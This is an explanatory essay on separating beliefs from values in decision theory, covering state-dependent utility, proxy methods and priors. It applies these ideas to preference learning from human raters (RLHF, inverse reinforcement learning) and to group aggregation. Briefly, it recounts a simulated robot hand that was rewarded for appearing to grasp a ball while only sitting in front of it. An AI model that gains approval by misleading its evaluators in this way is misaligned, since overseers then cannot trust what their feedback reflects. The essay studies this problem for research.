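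Savage's conditions don't prevent this. They require a person to rank outcomes the same way in every state, so someone who prefers more money to less when the action works must also prefer more money when the action fails. But they don't require the same sum to be worth as much to that person in both cases. Edi Karni, an economist quoted in Jean Baccelli's *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (2019), calls that further requirement a convention, because the conditions don't imply it and no choice could test it.

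### A wife's insurance

The economist Elias Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, illustrates the problem with a woman whose husband is paralysed and may or may not recover. She can pay a premium of $10,000 for insurance that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed, and she is indifferent between buying it and not buying it. If he recovers she will have lost $10,000, and if he doesn't she will be $90,000 ahead. Assuming that she has no special liking or dislike for risk, her indifference means that:

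P(recovery) × 10,000 × (worth of a dollar if he recovers) = P(paralysis) × 90,000 × (worth of a dollar if he does not)

If a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not her husband recovers, she is 90% confident that he will. But she loves him, and extra money may mean much more to her if he is well.

| Worth of a dollar if he recovers, compared with if he does not | Her probability of recovery |
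|---|---|
| The same | 90% |
| 3 times as much | 75% |
| 9 times as much | 50% |
| 81 times as much | 10% |

The error could also be in the opposite direction. If the cost of his care made a dollar worth twice as much while he was paralysed, she would be about 95% confident.

Any row of the table is enough to predict which insurance she will buy. But Tsakas points out that the rows may lead to different predictions about other things, such as whether she will book a holiday for next summer. Similarly, an AI can predict which bets Ben will take without separating his beliefs from his values, but it needs to separate them before it passes his estimate of the risk on to Ana or decides whether to show him more evidence. Systems that infer rewards from behaviour face this problem too.

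Paying people for accurate forecasts does not separate their beliefs from their values. Under the quadratic scoring rule, the most popular payment rule, a forecaster receives a fixed sum minus a penalty that grows with the square of the error. Someone who is indifferent to risk and values money equally whatever happens does best by reporting honestly. But if the wife thinks her husband has a 10% chance of recovering, and money is worth 81 times as much to her if he does, she does best by reporting 90%. That answer pays well if he recovers, which is when she values money most.

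This affects research on motivated reasoning. Suppose some voters would move abroad if their candidate lost, and their money would buy less there. If researchers pay them for accurate forecasts, the payment is worth more to them if their candidate wins. They therefore have a reason to overstate the candidate's chances, even if they judge those chances accurately. Tsakas argues that studies may therefore exaggerate how much people believe what they want to believe.

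### What Savage conceded to Aumann

Tsakas adapted the example from one in the *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, which the economist Jacques Drèze published in 1987 as part of their correspondence. In the version in Baccelli's *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (2015), Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. Mr Smith is a surgeon, so she wants to know what he thinks of her chances. She asks a decision theorist to find out by offering him bets.

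Suppose that Mr Smith gives the operation a 50% chance of success, and that his wife's death would make him more cautious with money. The utility of a prize would equal its amount if she lived, but only the square root of that amount if she died. A prize of 100 would therefore have a utility of 100 or 10, and a prize of 9 would have a utility of 9 or 3. The theorist lets him bet either on her death or on an event that has a 10% chance and can happen only if she lives. For a prize of 100 he bets on the 10% event, because 0.1 × 100 is more than 0.5 × 10. For a prize of 9 he bets on her death, because 0.5 × 3 is more than 0.1 × 9. These choices imply opposite rankings of which event he thinks more likely, which violates one of Savage's conditions, so the theorist can at least see that something is wrong.

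Other reactions are impossible to detect. If Mr Smith would enjoy money half as much after her death, his bets satisfy all of Savage's conditions, and the theorist concludes that he gives the operation a two-thirds chance of success. If he would be too devastated to care about money, he pays nothing for any bet on her death. The theorist concludes that he is certain she will live, although he still thinks the chance is 50%.

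Baccelli imagines a political expert who expects a certain candidate to win but dreads it so much that she would not care about any betting winnings afterwards. Her bets would mislead anyone who wanted to learn from her forecast. For the same reason, an AI should be especially careful about inferring the risk of a disaster from the bets of people who would suffer most from it.

Savage replied that such cases need a fuller description of the outcomes. In his view, Mr Smith is choosing between outcomes such as "$50 and the operation has failed", not just sums of money. This removes the contradiction between Mr Smith's bets, but it makes Savage's method hard to apply, because it requires people to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including one that yields "$50 and the operation has succeeded" in a state where the operation fails. Baccelli also objects that the new description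 rules out state-dependent utility by definition, even though economists who study insurance have good reason to allow it.

Savage admitted to Aumann that the problem was serious, but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

### Which outcome stays the same?

In *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed that a person's probabilities can depend on what an observer counts as a constant outcome. Baccelli gives a simple version with two currencies, A and B. One unit of B is worth one unit of A if a certain event happens, and two units of A if it does not.

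Suppose someone who is indifferent to risk would equally like to receive 100 A if the event happens or 100 A if it does not. An observer who counts in A concludes that the person gives the event a probability of 1/2. The same person would equally like 200 B if the event happens or 100 B if it does not, because each is worth 200 A. An observer who counts in B concludes that the probability is 1/3. Both observers describe the person's choices correctly, but they make different assumptions about which currency keeps its value, and the choices are consistent with either assumption.

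A similar problem arises with real money. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, David Matolcsi (2026) imagines offering people a choice between one dollar if there is no hyperinflation in the next ten years and ten dollars if there is. Choosing the one dollar does not show that they think hyperinflation is unlikely, because ten dollars would buy very little after hyperinflation. Matolcsi suggests using a prize that has nothing to do with the event, such as a happy planet appearing far away. If someone is indifferent between the planet appearing in the event of hyperinflation and a random number generator giving it a 10% chance of appearing, their probability of hyperinflation is 10%.

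A happy planet works better than money as the prize, but we still have to judge that it would be equally valuable in both cases. Matolcsi thinks this is reasonable for hyperinflation but less so for the number of alien civilisations, since one more happy planet might matter less in a universe already full of life. Also, nobody can actually offer a planet as a prize, so people can only say what they would choose.

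### Evidence beyond ordinary choices

Other proposed solutions also go beyond ordinary choices. Karni and the economist David Schmeidler rely on hypothetical preferences. In his ordinary bets, the Mr Smith who would enjoy money half as much after his wife's death gives twice as much weight to a dollar he receives if she lives as to a dollar he receives if she dies. This ratio of 2 to 1 combines his beliefs with his values. Karni and Schmeidler would then have him compare imaginary gambles over outcomes such as "$50 and the operation has succeeded", in which the theorist states the chance of each outcome. His own beliefs play no part in these comparisons, so they reveal that money is worth twice as much to him if she lives. Dividing the first ratio by the second shows that he believes she is equally likely to live or die.

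To answer, Mr Smith has to compare gambles that give the operation different chances of success, and even compare "$100 and the operation has succeeded" with "$0 and the operation has failed". Baccelli calls these "impossible choices", because nobody will ever be able to make them. The method assumes that Mr Smith can set his own beliefs aside, that he knows how he would feel in each case, and that his imaginary and real preferences agree within each state. Even then, it cannot recover the beliefs of the devastated Mr Smith, although it can show that he would not care about money after her death, rather than that he thinks her death impossible.

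Drèze looked instead at people who can influence the outcome, a situation that decision theorists call moral hazard. Suppose an archer hits a target 50% of the time when relaxed and 80% of the time when concentrating, and chooses how hard to concentrate depending on the bet. An observer might try to rescale the archer's utilities as before, by a factor a for hits and b for misses. The probabilities would have to be divided by the same factors, and they must still add up to 1 at both levels of concentration:

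0.5/a + 0.5/b = 1

0.8/a + 0.2/b = 1

The only solution is a = b = 1, so no rescaled pair fits. Baccelli proves a general version, which requires at least as many independent sets of probabilities as there are states. It assumes that influencing the outcome is no burden to the person, or always the same burden, and that the worth of an outcome does not depend on which bet the person took. Mr Smith is not performing the operation, so the result does not help in his case. Ben may be able to make a failure less likely by watching the AI closely, but that takes effort, which breaks the first assumption.

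Baccelli also found an exception to the identification problem. Some people are so unsure of the probabilities that they consider several sets of them and judge each act by the set that makes it look worst. Different acts then involve different probabilities, as they do for the archer, so choices can sometimes identify these people's beliefs even if they have no influence over the outcome, given the same restriction on how utilities may vary. If someone follows Savage's theory perfectly and has no influence over the outcome, their choices still cannot identify their beliefs.

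Watching Ben respond to evidence would show an AI that he took the evidence into account, but not what risk he started with. Suppose that he refuses the action at first and approves it after a test in which no alarm sounds. He would do this if he began with a 20% risk and an L of 100, and also if he began with a 5% risk and the rescaled utilities, because the evidence changes the odds by the same factor in both cases.

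In 2019 the economist Jay Lu proposed a way round this that also uses how often each piece of evidence appears. If Ben thinks the probability of failure is 5%, he should expect the alarm to sound in about 24% of tests. If he thinks it is 20%, he should expect 35%. An observer who sees many of his choices, each after an independent test, can work out which figure fits. But this identifies his beliefs only if he expects alarms about as often as they really sound, which is a lot to assume about someone who may be misjudging the risk. Tsakas adds that the method needs many observations, so it cannot be used for a single event such as the husband's recovery.

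### Tsakas's proxy method

Tsakas's own solution is to ask the wife about something else, which he calls a proxy. Suppose her husband is in a drug trial and has a 50% chance of getting the drug rather than a placebo. She knows the odds, but not which one he received. The method has four steps.

1. She says how likely it is that he received the drug if he recovers. Her answer is 80%, and she receives a payment for accuracy only if he does recover.
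2. She says how likely it is that he received the drug if he stays paralysed. Her answer is 40%, and she receives a payment for this answer only if he does stay paralysed.
3. The two answers must average to the known 50% when weighted by her probabilities of recovery and paralysis. Since 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%, her overall probability of recovery is 25%.
4. These numbers determine the probability of every combination, as in the table below. The placebo has no effect, so the placebo row shows what she would have believed without the trial. Her probability of recovery is 5% / (5% + 45%) = 10%.

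| | He recovers | He stays paralysed |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 20% | 30% |
| Placebo | 5% | 45% |

Neither answer depends on whether money is worth more to her if he recovers or if he is paralyzed, because each payment depends on a comparison within only one of those cases. Together, the 10% and her insurance choice then imply that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he is paralyzed.

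The method still makes assumptions about her values, but more plausible ones. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she must not care whether he had the drug. This assumption would be false if the drug had unpleasant side effects. She must also believe that the placebo makes no difference and accept that the chance of getting the drug was 50%. We cannot test any of these assumptions from her choices. Finally, she must think the drug affects his chances of recovery, which we can test from her answers.

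If no trial is available, Tsakas suggests creating a proxy from a prediction that may be genuine or random. An AI could show Ben an alarm and tell him that there is a 50% chance it came from the real test and a 50% chance a random generator produced it. If he trusts the test's error rates and puts the risk of failure at 5%, he should put the probability that the alarm was real at 80% if the action fails and 46% if it works. If he puts the risk at 20%, his answers should be 73% and 36%.

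These answers are close together, and small mistakes matter. If the wife had said 45% instead of 40% in the second step, the method would have put her probability of recovery at 5.7% instead of 10%. Tsakas acknowledges that people often update incorrectly and struggle to reason about hypothetical cases, but treats these as separate problems. They may be the main obstacle to using the method outside a textbook example.

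The simplest alternative is to ask people what they believe. Nau, who helped to discover the link between bets and common priors, argued that true probabilities make sense only as something people reveal through "unsubstantiated verbal reports". Economists tend to distrust such reports because people may not act on them, and the experiments on partisan answers showed that people sometimes say things they do not believe. But every method so far requires either something other than ordinary choices or an assumption about people's values. An AI that can talk to Ben has little reason to rely only on his choices. It can ask how likely he thinks a failure is, how bad it would be and why, and then check whether his answers fit what he does.

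### Priors as degrees of caring

These methods all assume that people have beliefs that exist separately from their choices. Tsakas assumes this too, but notes an older view on which a person's probabilities are only part of a model that summarises their choices. On that view, there is no fact beyond Ben's choices about whether he thinks a failure is likely or would mind it a great deal, so an observer can use whichever description is more convenient.

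In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Wei Dai (2009), by contrast, considers three readings of a prior over entire possible worlds and finds them all arbitrary. Perhaps only one world is real, and the prior describes beliefs about which one it is. Perhaps all possible worlds are real, and the prior describes either beliefs about which one a person is in or how real each world is. Before people have observed anything, they have no information that could favour one prior over another, yet any particular prior contains information. For example, a prior that favours simple worlds contains a choice of language.

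Wei Dai therefore leans towards a fourth reading, in which all possible worlds are real and a prior measures how much a person cares about each one. Expected utility multiplies probabilities by utilities, so the probabilities can be reinterpreted as degrees of caring without changing any decision. These weights are still arbitrary, but people are allowed to have arbitrary values. Wei Dai admits that this reading adds another hard problem to the task of working out one's values.

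One reader objected that the difference between a creationist and an atheist would then be a matter of taste, and asked why people should not care only about worlds in which everything goes well for them. Wei Dai replied that most people do not have such preferences. If someone gave them a conclusive argument that all possible worlds were real, they would probably not spend all their money on lottery tickets, which suggests that they already care more about simple worlds. His reply explains why wishful thinking is unusual, but it gives no reason to criticise someone who cares only about the worlds where the ticket wins.

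Matolcsi builds on Wei Dai's work but is uneasy about this consequence. If someone says there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is in the next room, Matolcsi does not want to treat this like a preference for vanilla ice cream.

In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson discusses the rescaling argument, which lets an economist describe any two people as having either the same prior or different priors, and so supports neither side. Hanson adds that calling an event unlikely means something different from saying that what happens in it matters less to you, so nobody can freely substitute one for the other. In a draft, *Realism and representations in decision theory*, the philosopher Edward Elliott makes the related point that two descriptions can predict the same preferences without being equivalent accounts of a person's mind.

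The dispute depends on whether beliefs do anything besides guide choices. Hanson's distinction would be easy to defend if beliefs also determined what people expect and what surprises them. Matolcsi replies that expectation and surprise also involve choices, because anticipating an event means betting time on thinking about it, and being surprised means losing such a bet. But people also spend time thinking about unlikely events that matter to them. Ben might plan carefully for a failure because it would be very bad, and still be astonished if it happened. His planning reflects both his beliefs and his values, while his astonishment seems to reflect only his beliefs. That favours Hanson for ordinary questions, such as whether an action will fail. Wei Dai's reading is harder to dismiss for priors over entire worlds, where no earlier evidence shows what anyone should expect.

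If Wei Dai is right, a difference in priors is itself a difference in values. Suppose Ana and Ben have shared all their evidence and made no mistakes, but still say 5% and 20%. They would differ in how much they care about the worlds in which such actions fail. Neither would be wrong, and an AI would have to look for a fair compromise, as it would if they wanted different holidays. It would still need to find out whether they had different information, but not whether their priors or their values differed. Hanson's argument from the origins of priors would also be much weaker, because it applies only to questions that have a correct answer.

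If Hanson is right, an AI still needs to know whether Ben thinks a failure is likely or would mind it a great deal, even when both explanations predict every choice he will make. A mistake could lead the AI to correct his values or defer to his errors. It could also mislead Ana. If Ben's 20% is a belief, it may reflect experience that she lacks. But if the AI calculated the 20% from the price he would pay for a ticket, and he only wanted the money for repairs, she can learn nothing about the risk from it.

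## What preference learning does when raters hold different beliefs

An AI that works with Ben can ask him how likely he thinks a failure is and how bad it would be. Developers who train AI systems on human preferences usually don't ask those questions. They collect choices from many people and train a system to infer what those people want, most often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) call RLHF the dominant way to align large language models with human values. Although some newer training relies on answers that a computer can check, they argue that human preferences remain central to safety training and evaluation.

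### From comparisons to a single score

In RLHF, raters compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score r, and then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores.

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, named after the statisticians who published it in 1952:

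P(rater chooses A over B) = e^(α × r(A)) / (e^(α × r(A)) + e^(α × r(B)))

Only the difference between the two scores matters. If α is 1, a rater chooses A half the time when the scores are equal, 73% of the time when A's score is higher by 1, and 88% of the time when it is higher by 2. With a larger α, raters choose the higher-scoring answer more often.

Training fits scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Standard systems use one set of scores for all raters. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hidden Consensus* that this treats the pooled choices as evidence of a single shared preference and any disagreement as random variation. If 60 out of 100 raters choose A over B, A's score will be about 0.41 higher than B's.

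The difference in reward is 0.41 whether all 100 raters slightly prefer A or 60 love it and 40 hate it. It is still 0.41 if the 40 rejected A only because they wrongly thought it recommended a dangerous dose of medicine. The formula has no term for what raters believe, so the reward model fits every choice as a value judgment.

### How Ben's mistake becomes a value

For example, Ben's L is 100, but he refused a 5% risk because he misread the report and thought the risk was 20%. A learner that assumes he knew the true figure will infer that his L is above 190. It will then turn down an action with the same gain and a 7% risk, which Ben would accept if he knew the true figure, since his real limit is about 9.1%.

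The error can be larger when the learner also uses how often Ben refuses. Suppose Ana and Ben each judge many actions like the first one, and α is 0.1.

| | Believed risk | L | Expected utility | Approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5% | 100 | +4.5 | 61% of the time |
| Ben | 20% | 100 | −12 | 23% of the time |
| One model fitted to both | 5% (assumed) | 254 (inferred) | −3.2 | 42% of the time |

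Ana and Ben mind a failure equally, but the pooled model's estimate of how much they mind it is two and a half times the true value. The model would reject the original action, which both would approve if they knew the true risk. Fitting the model to Ben's choices alone would give an L of 430. Adding more raters does not help if they make the same mistake, because the extra data only narrows the estimate around the wrong number.

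Here the AI ends up too cautious, but the opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose Ben approves an action because he thinks it has a 5% chance of failure, when the true chance is 15%. A learner that assumes he knew the true risk infers that his L is below 57, and may then take other risks that he would refuse if he understood them.

### Beliefs about what the AI did

Raters can also be wrong about what they have just seen. In an early case, a developer wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. Raters watching a video sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when the hand was only in front of it, so their approval rewarded the wrong behaviour. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating the approval as a response to what the raters thought had happened. If a learning algorithm is told that the raters thought they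 saw a grasp, it can infer that they like grasping and stop rewarding the hand for being in front of the ball.

The model describes events by features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. An event's true value is the sum of the features that were present, each multiplied by how much the rater likes it. The rater's feedback is the same sum, but over the features the rater believes were present. If the learner knows those beliefs, it can infer the value of each feature from the feedback.

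A rater's feedback is sometimes consistent with several different sets of values. Suppose a rater always believes that a hand that grasps the ball also lifts it. The feedback then shows only the combined value of grasping and lifting, so the learner cannot infer how much a grasp without a lift is worth. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears when the rater's beliefs vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur.

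It is hard to know what raters believe. Lang and Forré show that the learner doesn't need an exact model of those beliefs, provided that the model it uses is flexible enough to represent the true one and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from a large AI system's internal representations, but their work is theoretical and mainly concerns a single evaluator. If some raters realise that the hand missed the ball and others don't, learning from their preferences requires knowing which raters believed what.

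### Beliefs about what the AI can do

Raters who agree about what happened may still disagree about what would happen if the AI tried it again. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff edge or a longer one inland. A rater who expects the trained car to drive perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If the car then learns to take that road but drives imperfectly, it may go over the edge. A rater who expects mistakes will prefer the inland road, which wastes time if the car turns out to drive well.

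These raters could have identical values. Standard RLHF cannot represent their disagreement because it scores a clip only by the rewards within it. The regret model also counts what could happen afterwards, but it assumes that raters imagine a perfect driver. Dandekar and colleagues keep the logistic formula and replace the perfect driver with the one the rater has in mind. Each action's score is then its advantage, which is how much better it is than what that imagined driver would do on average, counting everything that follows.

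Perfection is therefore not always the right thing for raters to imagine. Dandekar and colleagues define ideal beliefs as those that would lead to the best behaviour training can produce from a given set of comparisons. They then prove a limit on the damage when a rater's beliefs differ from the ideal:

performance after training ≥ best achievable performance − δ / (1 − γ)

Here δ is the size of the rater's error about the value of one action in one situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0.9, an error of 1 can reduce total performance by at most 10. If there are several errors, the largest one determines the limit. A more precise version weights each error by how often the AI encounters that situation, so an error about a situation it rarely encounters does little harm.

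The simple bound assumes that raters choose without randomness and that the AI learns about each situation separately. But training a large neural network on one situation changes its behaviour in others. Dandekar and colleagues therefore also ran a simulation on a seven-by-seven grid with a goal worth +200 and two cliff squares worth −200. The agent made random moves at a fixed rate, while the simulated rater assumed a rate that could differ from the actual one. The table shows the average return after training.

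| Rate the rater assumed | True rate 0% | True rate 10% | True rate 30% | True rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs gave the best result in three of the four columns. In the fourth, where the true rate was 10%, a rater who assumed perfection did better. When the agent moved at random half the time, assuming 10% led to a lower return than assuming 0%, although 10% was closer to the true rate. The simulation supports the claim that raters should not always assume perfection, but accurate beliefs are only a rough guide to the best outcome.

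### An experiment with driving videos

Dandekar and colleagues also tested whether beliefs about an AI's abilities affect real people's choices. They randomly assigned 259 people to three groups. One group first watched a simulated self-driving car obey the traffic laws and overtake safely. Another watched the car drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but in each pair one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. For example, one car overtook a slow driver and the other stayed behind it.

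After attention checks, 146 people remained, and the researchers randomly removed eight to leave 46 in each group. They averaged each person's answers, using only those the person was extremely confident about. People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe car (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. In a random pair with one person from each of these two groups, the person who had seen the crash was 31 percentage points more likely than the other to be the more cautious one. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video.

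The study shows that a short video can change the preferences a reward model learns from, even when all the raters see the same clips. The video may have done this by changing beliefs, but watching a crash might also make people mind crashes more, which would be a change in values. Dandekar and colleagues asked the two groups that saw a video what skills the car needed to learn, and had GPT-4 rate how safe the car seemed from their comments. The ratings were lower for the group that saw the crash. This is evidence that the video changed beliefs, but it does not rule out a change in values as well.

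Raters who have used different AI systems come with different expectations, even if they aren't shown a video. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about a system's known limitations and showing them what it currently does. They warn that the examples must be representative, because a developer could steer raters towards the answers it wanted by hiding failures.

### Separating goals from beliefs

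Another approach is to infer beliefs and goals together. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot that should quickly reach a treasure on a grid. In clip A, the robot takes one step and ends at the left edge, while in clip B it takes two steps. Someone who thinks the left edge is a dead end will prefer B. Someone who thinks the grid wraps round, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, will prefer A because it brings the robot closer to the treasure.

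Suppose the rater chooses A but the grid does not wrap round. A learner that knows this, and assumes that the rater knows it too, will conclude that the rater values the left edge for its own sake. Marklund and Van Roy avoid this by giving each clip a score with two parts, which they call the bootstrapped return:

score of a clip = rewards during the clip + value the rater expects from its final state onwards

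The learner estimates both parts from the choices. It can attribute the preference for A to a high expected value at the left edge, without adding any reward there. In chess, it could similarly learn that a player likes capturing the queen only because doing so usually helps them win.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that the rewards found in this way match the person's real goals even when the person's beliefs are wrong. They assume that some reward function describes those goals, that the person imagines the future in the same way when judging every clip, and that the person believes no clip changes how often each state occurs in the long run.

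This method can succeed where ordinary choices fail because the rater compares things that have already happened. Suppose Ben compares a record of ten successes and one failure with a record in which the AI did nothing. If he finds them equally good and expects the same future after each, his L is 100, whatever he thinks the risk of failure is. But the method does not correct mistakes about what the clip shows, such as thinking that the robot hand grasped the ball when it didn't. It may also help less with chatbots, because much of what they produce, such as medical advice, matters mostly for what happens after the answer ends.

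### When beliefs and rewards are both recoverable

Economists have worked on the same problem for decades. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares economists' methods with those of computer scientists, who call inferring rewards from behaviour "inverse reinforcement learning". Both fields find that choices alone do not determine a person's rewards, beliefs and patience. If someone has three options in each of ten situations, complete data on how often they choose each option gives 20 independent numbers, but by Rawat and Rust's count, the model behind those choices has 321 unknowns.

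Researchers therefore have to add assumptions. One common assumption, called rational expectations, is that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. This makes the rewards much easier to infer, but it rules out Ben's mistake. Other researchers treat the reward as known and infer the beliefs. Professional tennis players presumably want to win, so a 2025 study set the reward at 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. It then used players' choices of where to serve to infer how likely they thought each serve was to succeed.

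Knowing the reward for one action in each situation can be enough. For example, a study of people reading serialised fiction assumed that giving up the story had a reward of zero. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong assumption of this kind can fit the data perfectly and still give false rewards. One can always explain a person's choices by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often they choose it, but those rewards may not predict what the person will do if circumstances change.

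Rawat and Rust report a 2021 proof that watching a person act in two environments is enough to determine their rewards, apart from an arbitrary constant, if the consequences of actions differ enough between the two. The proof assumes that the researcher knows what consequences the person expects.

The AI could create a second environment for Ben by offering him actions and telling him the risk of each. Suppose he accepts a stated risk of 9% and refuses one of 10%. If he believes the stated figures, his L must be between 90 and 101. The AI can then infer that when he earlier refused an action without being told its risk, he thought the risk was above about 9%. This works only if he minds a failure equally in both settings, which the AI cannot determine from his choices.

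People's beliefs may also change while the learner is inferring their preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still discovering what is best for them. If we assume only that their mistakes become negligible on average over time, the learner can find the action they prefer in each situation but cannot generally learn how they rank the other actions. Stronger assumptions about how they choose let it learn more.

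### What stays ambiguous

Even a good model of behaviour leaves some rewards undetermined. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this is harmless if people choose according to the logistic formula and the AI uses the inferred rewards in the same environment with the same probabilities. Every reward function that fits people's choices then ranks the AI's possible courses of action in the same way.

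The problem arises when the probabilities change. Suppose Ben knows that the risk is 5%, and the action is worth +4.5 to him. A gain of 10 and an L of 100 fit this value, but so do a gain of 100 and an L of 1,810. At a 6% risk, the first pair makes the action worth +3.4, while the second makes it worth −14.6. With larger numbers in the second pair, an even smaller increase in risk would make the action's value negative under that pair while it stays positive under the first.

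This is why a slight error about someone's beliefs can lead to a large error about their values. Skalse and Abate measure the difference between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that if the learner is wrong at all about the probabilities behind a person's behaviour, it cannot guarantee an error below 0.5, a level they consider very large. By contrast, being wrong about α, which represents how erratic Ben is, does not change how the learner ranks courses of action.

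These are worst cases. A learner that starts by assuming moderate values would choose 100 over 1,810 and would often be right. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments from 2021 in which inferred rewards improved as the model of human behaviour became more accurate. But a general preference for simple explanations is not enough. They report a 2018 proof that a learner that must infer both what people want and how they choose from the same behaviour can always find simple explanations that are badly wrong.

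### What rater disagreement contains

So far we have assumed that each rater has definite beliefs and values. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many ratings reflect neither. They divide ratings into genuine preferences, preferences people construct on the spot, errors caused by the rating task, and "non-attitudes", which are responses people give only because they have to answer.

The evidence comes from two collections of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. A pair of similar items rated by the same person counted as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. About 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent, although some of the PluriHarms pairs differed in meaning. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

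Among 44 inconsistent cases in PRISM where the prompt and answer were identical, Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as errors and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions do not describe ratings in general, because the researchers examined only inconsistent ones. The classifications also depend on their judgment of whether a prompt gives people anything to have a preference about.

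Removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms changed the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts. More consistent raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Inconsistency therefore does not cancel out as random noise would. The scale may explain part of this pattern, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or discounting inconsistent raters would produce better reward models.

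Their categories also don't include mistaken beliefs. In PluriHarms, one person gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same person gave 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this difference as a preference constructed from the wording. But the person may not have realised that the second request was dangerous. If so, explaining the danger would help more than removing the rating.

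Consistency checks would not catch Ben's mistake either. He misread a report, so he will refuse the action both today and next month, and a developer who kept only consistent raters would keep Ben and his 20% figure.

Some disagreements involve no mistake. If asked when Malaysia became independent, one person may say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and another may say 1963, when Malaysia was formed. They can agree on all the history and differ only in how they understand the question. Chua and colleagues use this example to argue that a reward model should not always look for a single best answer.

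Twenty Malaysians judged three answers to each of 107 prompts on locally relevant subjects. Three of them saw each prompt and could accept as many answers as they liked. For 79% of the prompts, at least two people accepted more than one answer. A developer who kept only the most popular answer to each prompt would keep the first of the three for 57 prompts and the third for only 14, though a majority accepted the first for 79 prompts and the third for 73.

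The 79% is weaker evidence of different points of view than it appears. Participants accepted 65% of the answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. The result does show that asking for one winner hides how many answers people find acceptable. A reward model loses less of this information than a simple vote because it scores every answer, but training a language model to maximise that score still favours the top-scoring answer.

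### Whether any dataset records beliefs

Some researchers now keep raters' disagreements in the training data. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 1,095 people in the United States and Germany gave 27,375 ratings of AI answers to prompts related to gender. Raters disagreed in 85.3% of cases, though this counts any difference on a five-point scale, even between "agree" and "strongly agree". Training on all the individual ratings reduced toxic output about 53% more than training on the majority's rating.

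The dataset records each rater's gender, age, ethnicity and politics, but these do not explain why people disagree. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. They may have thought the answers less likely to hurt anyone, or they may have expected the same hurt but minded it less. A model trained on each group's ratings would reproduce this difference without revealing which explanation was correct.

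None of these datasets appears to separate how likely raters think an outcome is from how good or bad they think it would be. Chua and colleagues come closer because they asked participants to explain briefly why they accepted or rejected each answer. Dandekar and colleagues also collected reasons, along with comments about the car's abilities, but only for a small experiment.

For some of the comparisons, a developer could also ask raters how likely the answer is to cause harm and how bad that harm would be. Ben would say 20% and 100, which fits his refusal and shows that the reward model should not raise his L. The developer could then tell him the true risk and ask him to choose again. Raters may find such questions hard, and some will invent a probability just as others invent a preference. Repeating a few questions later, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend for ratings, would identify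 some of the invented answers.

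## Combining people's judgments when both beliefs and values differ

Suppose a developer asks Ana and Ben how likely they think a failure is and how bad it would be, and both answer honestly. The AI still has to turn two probabilities and two utility functions into one decision. Most people think it should at least satisfy the Pareto condition, which requires the group's ranking to place one option above another if everyone prefers it. This condition largely determines how to combine people's values when they have the same beliefs. But when both their beliefs and their values differ, no acceptable rule can satisfy it while treating the group as a single rational agent.

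### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 Harsanyi considered people who agree on the probabilities and differ only in their values. He assumed that each person maximises expected utility, that the group does too, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of theirs:

u_group(x) = a × u_Ana(x) + b × u_Ben(x) + constant

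If two options give every member the same expected utility, the group must be indifferent between them, so the group's score for an option can depend only on its members' expected utilities. A coin toss between two options is worth the average of the two, both to each member and to the group. Only a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities always preserves these averages.

In the earlier case where Ana and Ben differ only in their values, the action is worth +4.5 to her and −3 to him, so the group approves it if Ana has more than 40% of the total weight. Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. In *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, Brandl (2020) derives equal weights from further conditions, after rescaling each person's utilities to run from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best.

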